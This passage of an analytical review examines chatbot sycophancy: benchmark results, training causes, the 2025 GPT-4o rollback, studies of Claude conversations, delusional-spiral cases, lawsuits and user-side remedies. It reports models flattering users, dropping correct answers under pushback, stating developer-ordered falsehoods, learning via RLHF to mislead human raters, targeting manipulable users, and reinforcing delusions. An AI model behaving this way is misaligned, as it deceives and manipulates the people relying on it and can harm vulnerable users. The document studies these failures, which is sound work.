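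Repeated objections have a clearer effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested models against a simulated user who disputed their position for ten turns. The models became steadily more likely to adopt the user's side in debates, and more likely to support a user's immediate wish when it conflicted with a long-term goal. Objections full of personal language and experience worked better than generic ones, but mildly personalised objections did not. A chatbot's concession after repeated objections is therefore very weak evidence that the user is right.

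A chatbot with memory may also go along with a user who refers to something they never told it, a mistake that can't occur in a fresh conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test for this, in which a model must reject plausible but false memories.

### Models of 2026

Developers report that newer models are less sycophantic. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 test sessions in which one AI model simulated users and other conditions while another scored the replies. The new model was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI made a similar claim for GPT-5 in 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, concluded that models are not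 on course to become sycophantic enough to polarise people's choices in the near future.

The Anthropic score covers excessive praise, agreement and apology that nobody asked for. A separate test, MASK, measures honesty under pressure. It first records what a model states as its belief, then checks whether the model will contradict that belief when a user or developer pushes it to. Across 904 prompts, the new model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

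The decline came from cases where the developer had instructed the model to state a falsehood, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model's written reasoning described the claim as false but the request as low in harm. The same model could therefore answer the same message honestly in one app and falsely in another, and users often can't see the instructions that cause the difference.

Factual error rates depend heavily on the questions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without web access on AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. Each right answer adds a point, each wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer scores zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 points per question. A model that answered every question would get that score with 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Mythos 5.1 declined some questions, so fewer than 21.5% of the answers it gave were wrong.

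Mythos 5.1 also declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. The two models are still not equally easy to rely on, because a user who accepts every answer gets a clear warning when a model declines to give one, and Mythos 5.1 declines less often.

Everyday questions produce far fewer errors. According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested its models on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access check the replies. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in late 2025, 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of replies contained at least one major error. The second figure matters more to someone who acts on a whole reply. GPT-5.1 Thinking made major errors in 8.8% of replies, compared with 7.3% for the earlier GPT-5 Thinking, so a newer version isn't always more accurate.

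These rates support the rule of accepting answers by default on ordinary questions, but they don't cover users who have already stated a wrong view. To cover those users, a developer would have to rerun the factual test with a mistaken opinion added to each question and publish both results.

### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models are trained to win human approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found that human raters, and models trained to imitate them, often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply. Many later papers repeated the explanation without testing whether other stages of training cause sycophancy.

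Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how strongly people prefer agreeable replies. They graded the agreeableness of replies from three large collections of human ratings. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a collection from five countries called Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

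Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable, since raters liked agreement with true claims. The collections differed most on moral claims that deserved correction, where Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. What a model learns from approval therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge.

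In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. The developer then trains it on example replies, and after that on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after each stage.

| Test | Model | Pre-training | Example replies | Preferences | Final version |
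|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when challenged | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Drops a right answer when challenged | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Drops a right answer when challenged | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
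| Shares the user's stated opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects the user's self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. The example replies produced the largest increases in sycophancy on the social test but reduced it in every model on the challenge test.

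The last column covers a further training stage, in which OLMo and Tülu were rewarded for answers a computer could check. Surprisingly, both models dropped right answers slightly more often after this stage, and OLMo's rate of sharing the user's opinion rose by almost 12 points. Rewarding accuracy on checkable problems evidently doesn't stop a model from echoing its user on other questions.

These results are strong evidence against the simple explanation that a neutral model learns to flatter from its raters. They are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because the three models are small and their developers did not train them on the reactions of hundreds of millions of users. If some of the example replies came from older chatbots, the models could also have learned habits that those chatbots had acquired through approval training. Yang and colleagues' tests could not separate this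 from other causes.

Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of people to score replies, and the judges' instructions can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges told to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony, and compared it with versions whose judges played those values down. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points after 1,000 training steps. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

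Training models to be friendly can have a similar downside. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training language models to sound warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. The Anthropic results fit this pattern, since Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models and scored lower on warmth than Mythos 5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that warmth and sycophancy are linked.

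Approval training can also harm users without making a model more agreeable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading and programming questions. After approval training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming. A test that counts how often a model agrees with its user would miss this, because a wrong answer can be convincing without matching the user's view. The study is the most direct evidence that approval training can lower the validity of the cues people use to judge an answer.

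Williams and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom would reward manipulative or harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated and the training was simpler than a commercial developer's, the experiment shows only that such targeting can arise. If it did, average scores would hardly change, and people couldn't rely on others' good experiences with a chatbot to predict how it would treat them.

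### What users could learn from the pattern

Users can correct for a slant in replies if it is regular. In these tests, its direction is fairly regular, since stated opinions, objections and profiles mostly shift replies towards the user. Wording also has a predictable effect. Wang and colleagues and the AI Security Institute both found that models agree more with a belief stated in the first person than with the same belief stated in the third person.

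How far replies shift toward agreeing with the user is much less predictable. It varies between model families and topics, and a memory profile can make a large difference or none. It can also change without the user doing anything. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new default model for everyday chats with ChatGPT. The name GPT-5.6 Sol then referred to one version in ChatGPT and an older one in the company's coding tool. Anthropic's safety filters can pass a conversation with Fable 5.1 to a different model partway through. A user who had learned how much to discount one model's agreement might therefore be applying the same discount to a different model.

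So users could learn which way to correct, but probably not by how much. They need only the direction to follow the simple rule of ignoring agreement and reconsidering after an objection. The Reddit comparison suggests extending that rule to lukewarm replies. If models turn disagreement into partial agreement when they address the author, then "there is some merit in this" may be a softened objection.

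The rule still depends on objections being honest, and efforts to reduce sycophancy could make them less so. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones) than Sonnet 4.6. That is a fault of tone, but a developer could go further and train a model to object just to seem independent. In the earlier example, the independent chatbot was right in 73% of its disagreements with the user. If it contradicted the user on a random fifth of the questions and judged the rest independently, it would be right in only 61% of its disagreements.

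## Records of real use and reported cases

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more agreeable. Tests can measure how far a model shifts its answers to suit a user, but not how such a change affects people who already rely on the chatbot.

### ChatGPT changes over a weekend

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the withdrawn version's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the model had also validated people's doubts,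 fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether replies are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

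The checks before release missed the problem because they relied partly on approval from test users, which was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' reactions.

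OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, so a person who had learned over several months how often ChatGPT was right when it agreed with them had no reason to reassess this. In the earlier worked example, a chatbot that switches from judging independently to echoing its user half the time lowers the accuracy of the answers they agree on from 86% to 69%. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figures for GPT-4o, because neither account reports how often its answers were wrong before and after the update. The episode is good evidence that a chatbot can change without warning, but not of how many people accepted a wrong answer as a result.

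User feedback also helped alert OpenAI over the weekend. This fits the laboratory finding that people notice agreement when it comes with too much praise, so a milder change might have lasted much longer.

### What people ask, and whether they could check the answer

Whether users can correct their trust depends partly on what they ask. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and requests for information 21.3%. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

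The data don't show whether users could check the answers, so we can only infer this from the topics. Programming gives the quickest feedback, but it accounted for only 4.2% of messages. Someone who asks ChatGPT to edit a paragraph can compare the result with the original. People can usually look up a fact, though many ask a chatbot to avoid doing that. Answers are hardest to check in practical guidance, which includes health advice and tutoring. Tutoring alone made up about 10% of messages, and a student who needs a subject explained will have trouble spotting a mistake in the explanation.

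Users therefore probably don't often get feedback without effort. This matters because, in experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the right answers followed a consistently wrong assistant as readily as a reliable one.

The mix of topics also depends on whose conversations researchers collect. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study whose main title is also *How People Use ChatGPT*, obtained 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves grew in all four countries, from a few percent to at least about a fifth, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression was a small share of use. The volunteers did online piecework and many were students, so they don't represent their countries. The study also counted whole conversations,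 and its records run to February 2026.

Chatbots' answers are especially hard to check in some local uses. Translation between Urdu and English was common in Pakistan, and a person who can't read one of the languages can't tell a fluent mistranslation from an accurate translation. Religious questions were common in Nigeria and Pakistan, and many of them have no answer that both a believer and a sceptic would accept.

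Researchers usually use language models to sort this many records, which adds another source of error. In *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms, a model's topic labels matched the agreed human labels for 82% of a sample of 100 messages. Quality is much harder to label than topic. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that Chatterji and colleagues validated their classifiers on 149 conversations, and that human raters barely agreed about the quality of an interaction, with an agreement score of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

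PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Sycophancy could produce this ratio, but so could an honest chatbot if "yes" was the right answer to about ten questions out of eleven. To distinguish the two, someone would have to establish the right answers, which the records don't contain.

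### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked directly for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The team defined a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it gave the user false beliefs, led them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or led them to act against their values. Since the team could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

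A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For false beliefs, "moderate" included validating a questionable belief, and "severe" included confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information.

| Outcome | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
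| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. This difference fits the feedback prediction, because a program that fails is hard to ignore, while a wrong theory about a partner's feelings may never be clearly tested. Other people's mental states were also the most common subject of potentially false beliefs. But people also bring more distress to conversations about relationships, so feedback can't explain all of the difference.

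Claude seldom invented facts in these conversations. More often, it validated what users already believed or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. In most groups of conversations with potential for false beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on, with users asking for validation, receiving it and building on it. The same loop produces the delusional spirals in the simulations.

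The percentages are not precise, as Sharma and colleagues themselves caution. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human ratings more than 95% of the time, but a rater who called every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported figure. The method can also miss cases, since a person who acts on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot how it went.

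In the conversations in these records that were rated as having moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, users rarely tested the beliefs against reality. This is weak evidence of how often users in general verify what a chatbot tells them. If someone questions a claim and Claude corrects it, the conversation is less likely to be rated moderate or severe. The transcripts also don't show when users check a claim elsewhere, such as in another browser tab.

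### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own.

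Someone who sends a breakup message written by Claude soon learns how the other person takes it, whereas someone with a new conspiracy theory may find no evidence against it. The ratings fit the feedback prediction, but part of the pattern comes from the method. The researchers often identified an action as harmful because the user expressed regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly.

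The ratings are consistent with laboratory findings that users often prefer agreeable replies, but they have two weaknesses that the experiments don't. People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more critical reply to the same message. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm also rose during the period, especially from about June 2025, which may reflect a change in Claude, in who rated it, or both.

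If developers trained directly on such ratings, they would risk repeating OpenAI's mistake. Sharma and colleagues tested one safeguard, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the full set, so the model neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor reduced how often they appeared.

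### Two men who suspected flattery

Reported cases are more useful for tracking one person's beliefs over weeks, which aggregate records can't show. Chandra and colleagues recount two of the best-known cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

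Torres started with work he could probably check. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals, more than half of whom had also first come to chatbots for practical work. They may have learned to trust the chatbot on tasks where it was reliable and then carried that trust over to questions where it wasn't. Nine interviews are too few to establish this, but the experiments on carrying trust from one question to the next make it plausible.

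Transcripts show that Torres and Brooks both began to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy but kept believing it. This is mainly relevant to the repair prediction, because suspicion alone gave them no better cue for telling good replies from bad ones.

Even a careful reasoner might not lose much confidence after deciding that a chatbot flatters. Suppose a trusting user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues is 99.2% sure after 12 agreements in a row. If the user then decides that the chatbot flatters half the time and may make things up to do so, the user should still be 83% sure. Only a user who concludes that the chatbot always flatters should return to 50%.

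But there are other explanations. Psychiatrists recognise delusions partly by their resistance to contrary evidence, so a theory of how people use cues may not apply once someone is delusional. Torres was also taking ketamine. Anyone who suspected flattery and closed the chat would never have become a reported case, so these two cases can't show how often suspicion works.

After Brooks recovered, he confronted the chatbot. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, it told him, in his paraphrase, that its priority was to keep users engaged at all costs. This is poor evidence of how OpenAI built the chatbot, because Brooks felt betrayed by then and it may have been agreeing with him again.

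### The Human Line Project

By late 2025, the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation founded by Etienne Brisson, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death suits. The project also collects chat logs, including some from the 19 people whose messages Mehta and colleagues modelled. Its support group, which Brooks helped to found, had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026).

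One of them, James, sent friends a newspaper article that mentioned the group. His friends had known that he was excited about an AI project but not how far he had been drawn in, and they replied with sympathy. James then contacted the group, where he and Brooks are now moderators. Friends can offer the outside view that a chatbot doesn't, but only if they know what the person has come to believe.

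Researchers can't use the 300 cases to estimate how common the problem is, because people volunteered them and are most likely to report the worst experiences. There is also no comparison group. If one adult in 5,000 developed a psychotic illness each year for reasons unconnected with chatbots, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 would have included about 100,000 such people, and many of them would have discussed their delusions with it. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use them.

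### Cases seen by doctors

Clinical reports add a medical history, which chat logs lack. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and moved on to personal questions. Over eight weeks, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward, where examination found no physical illness or drug use. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

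Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The order of events is consistent with that, but early mania can make a person work obsessively and talk for hours, so the illness may have caused some of the chatbot use. The case also fits poorly with a simple version of the feedback prediction, because the belief survived even though anyone can compare a stock market forecast with the next day's prices. Feedback can correct people only if they look at it and accept it as evidence.

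*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study at one large medical centre where 61% of the patients with chatbot-related psychosis were having their first episode. This suggests that early psychosis may be a vulnerable period, but the figure would indicate no special risk if 61% of all the centre's psychosis patients who used chatbots were also in their first episode. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre likewise calls such cases rare. He considers them more likely in people with existing mental health problems, but says they also occur in people without any, typically after hours of using chatbots instead of seeing people, sleeping or even eating.

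Isolation and exhaustion could each make a person's judgment worse even if the chatbot didn't change. They also remove the people and pauses that might have led someone to check. We can't separate these effects from the effect of the chatbot's agreement in any of these cases.

### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits, including one by Brooks, were already under way.

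The states have yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that the April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic and that none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The company says this result was unintended, whereas the states argue that agreeableness was part of the design. In response to the suits, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and other protections for young users, but conceded that no system is perfect.

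The suits rest on consumer protection law, and one of their main claims is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. A court could rule either way on that claim without deciding whether a chatbot's agreement with users causes delusions. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

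A private lawsuit from April 2026 alleges a kind of harm that records of chatbot users would miss. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a woman's claim that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false reports, in a clinical style, that portrayed her as dangerous. He allegedly sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. If so, the recipients had to judge the reports without having asked the chatbot anything, and they may not have known that a chatbot had helped write them.

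## Trials of habits and designs meant to improve reliance

The repair prediction is that changing the rule people use, or the environment they use it in, should make their reliance on chatbots more accurate. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious doesn't count, because they will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### Rules that people can learn

Boosting means teaching people skills that help them make informed choices in line with their own goals. Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, contrast it with nudging, which changes behaviour by changing how options are presented. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension by default. When the employer removes the default, people tend to go back to what they did before. A skill should last, and people can decide whether to use it.

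Some boosts are simple rules. In one trial, owners of tiny businesses learned rules of thumb such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers and writing an IOU for any transfer. Their bookkeeping improved substantially more than that of owners given conventional accounting training. In another trial, people learned to turn probabilities into counts in less than two hours, and they were just as good at it three months later. But a chatbot's reply may change with the user's new habit, whereas the percentages in a medical leaflet stay the same however the reader works with them. Herzog and Hertwig also acknowledge that very few studies have measured how long boosts last.

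Lopez-Lopez and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots. They identify four points where a user could step in and give an if-then rule for each.

| Intervention point | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | The task could have real consequences | Decide whether the chatbot is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and consult an independent source |
| During the conversation | You feel very confident, or the answer seems unusually smooth | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style |
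| Over days or weeks | You keep rephrasing the same question | Pause, or ask for alternatives and for reasons your framing might mislead you |
| Before acting | The stakes are more than trivial | Make an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and wait before a major decision |

The paper proposes these rules but reports no trial of them. The rule for use during a conversation also has a weak trigger. Chatbot answers are nearly always smooth, so users can't tell from smoothness which ones to challenge. Users also can't count on noticing agreement, since most students in the debugging study by Bo and colleagues failed to notice it. A trigger that users can't miss, such as being about to spend money or take a medicine, would probably work better.

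### Keeping an opinion out of the question

A chatbot can't echo a user's opinion if it has no way of detecting it. In the earlier worked example, hiding the user's opinion from the half-echoing chatbot would raise its accuracy from 70% to 80%. Agreement also becomes useful evidence again, because the chatbot reached its answer without knowing the user's.

Users should give the chatbot the facts but hold back their own conclusions. A patient asking about a rash needs to mention the new medicine they started last week, but can leave out "I'm sure it's an allergy."

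Developers could automate this habit. UK AISI tested instructions telling a model to turn a statement such as "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" into "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" In one version, the model reworded the message and then answered it. In the other, a separate model reworded the message and passed on only the question. UK AISI compared both versions with a plain instruction to respond "without being sycophantic".

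The plain instruction cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%. Rewording by the same model cut them by about 62%, and rewording by a separate model by about 81%. Using a separate model probably worked best because the answering model never received the opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut the odds by only about 21%.

These relative reductions are large, but the scores were low to begin with. The median across the conditions was 1 on a scale from 0 to 15. The questions were debatable and had no correct answer, AI models did the scoring, and nobody read the replies to make a decision. The trial therefore shows that rewording improves the environment, but not that it makes users more accurate.

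A question can still reveal the user's view. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined real conversations about health and found that people seeking treatment advice commonly asked leading questions, many of them about treatments that might be inappropriate. A system that only converts statements into questions would not change "Would antibiotics help my cold?", even though "What helps a cold?" reveals less. Memory and earlier messages can also reveal an opinion, so the habit works best in a new conversation with memory turned off.

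### Warnings about flattery

Warnings are meant to change how people interpret a chatbot's replies without changing the replies themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the conversation that identified the chatbot as AI. A third saw a banner that added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth saw this warning and a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

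The notice that the chatbot was AI, the kind recent legislative proposals focus on, had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to make amends.

This looks like the failure that the repair prediction rules out, in which people trust the answers less without judging any better. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as it reduced perceived objectivity (0.11). The uncertainty range for the effect on that belief ran from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, and the researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, so they can't exclude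 a small but worthwhile benefit. Nobody knew who was really at fault in these conflicts, so greater doubt would not always have been an improvement.

Other trials had similar results. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions. They also cite a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson about AI failed to reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

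A warning can work well against a chatbot that argues with its user. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The chatbot argued against each person's initial position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Some participants first read that AI models can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48%. When the researchers pooled the results in points, the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue had no detectable additional effect. The warning did not significantly reduce overall trust in AI.

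The two results are nearly opposite. Warned users of the flattering chatbot trusted it less but kept the view it supported, while warned users of the arguing chatbot kept their general trust in AI but moved less toward its view. One explanation is that people in both experiments relied on what they already thought, which would protect them from a chatbot that argues against their view but not from one that agrees with it. The experiments also differed in topic, model and wording, so confirming this would require a trial that gave the same warning with both kinds of chatbot.

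The informed users simulated by Chandra and colleagues benefited from knowing about flattery, but they could calculate how much to discount each reply. A banner warns people that a chatbot may flatter them but doesn't help them tell when it has.

### Confidence labels

A confidence label is meant to supply the missing cue. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at 500 mg, five times the correct dose. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, a source label or both.

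People barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, they rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, a "high" reading raised the rating by about as much as being right did, 0.15 points. The indicator was a useless cue in this experiment, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to be marked "high". We therefore can't infer from this result how much an accurate indicator would help.

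The same figures do allow a rough estimate of how much accurate confidence labels would help. Being right and carrying a "high" label each independently raised an answer's rating by about 0.15 points. If every right answer were labeled "high" and every wrong answer "low", right answers would be rated about 0.3 points above wrong ones, twice the gap from correctness alone. People would still rate wrong answers above the middle of the scale. Steyvers and colleagues had more success with confidence expressed in an answer's opening words, perhaps because their participants judged many answers and knew their task was to estimate accuracy.

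People also disagree about what a label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. For that person, even an accurate label could increase over-reliance.

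Adaptation could make the confidence label misleading. If a user's opinion sways the model's answer, it may also raise the model's confidence in that answer, so the label would show the highest confidence when the chatbot is repeating the user's opinion. A developer could avoid this by calculating confidence from a neutral version of the question that leaves out the conversation history.

### Counterarguments from the same chatbot

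Users can easily ask a chatbot for the strongest counterargument, and the answer may include something they hadn't considered. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that users could also set a standing instruction for the chatbot to act as devil's advocate, so that they wouldn't have to remember to ask.

A chatbot asked for a counterargument will usually give one whether the user is right or wrong, so getting one is no evidence of a mistake. An unprompted objection can be evidence, because the chatbot could have agreed instead. The earlier rule of ignoring agreement and taking objections seriously therefore doesn't apply to objections the user requested.

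An argument's quality might still help users judge whether a position is true if false positions were harder to defend. Jones and colleagues found that false positions were harder to defend, but mainly when the listener already felt sure of an answer. Counterarguments are therefore least helpful as a test for the people who know least about the subject. Weak counterarguments are also risky because a user who easily dismisses one may become more confident.

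Asking for a counterargument also keeps the search focused on the user's opinion. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people found the rule only about half as often when the assistant contradicted their guess as when it ignored it. The puzzle is very different from a debate about a career, but the result suggests that it might help to ask an open question as well, such as what information would decide the matter.

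Users can learn more from the request by asking for the best case on each side in separate new conversations, without revealing which side they favour. They can then look for claims to check elsewhere. If the case against buying a house relies on a planned motorway, they can check the council's website to see whether one is planned.

### Second models and shared errors

The more a second adviser's mistakes differ from the first's, the more useful a second opinion is. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and each model gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4. When they agree, they are therefore right about 94% of the time (64 out of 68).

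Now suppose the models learned from similar material and give the same wrong answers to 12 questions. Each also makes 8 errors of its own, so both are right on 72. They agree on 84 questions and are right on 86% of those.

| Errors of the two models | Questions on which they agree | Shared answer is right | Errors of the first model that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 68 | 94% | 16 of 20 |
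| Partly shared | 84 | 86% | 8 of 20 |
| Identical | 100 | 80% | None |

The models that share errors agree more often, so they look more reliable even though their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. A user can't tell from the answers alone whether two models share errors. That takes testing both on questions with known answers and looking at the ones the first model gets wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the second model should still get about 80% of these right, but in the middle row of the table it gets only 40% right. Models from different companies can still share errors, because their developers may use similar text, similar training methods or each other's outputs.

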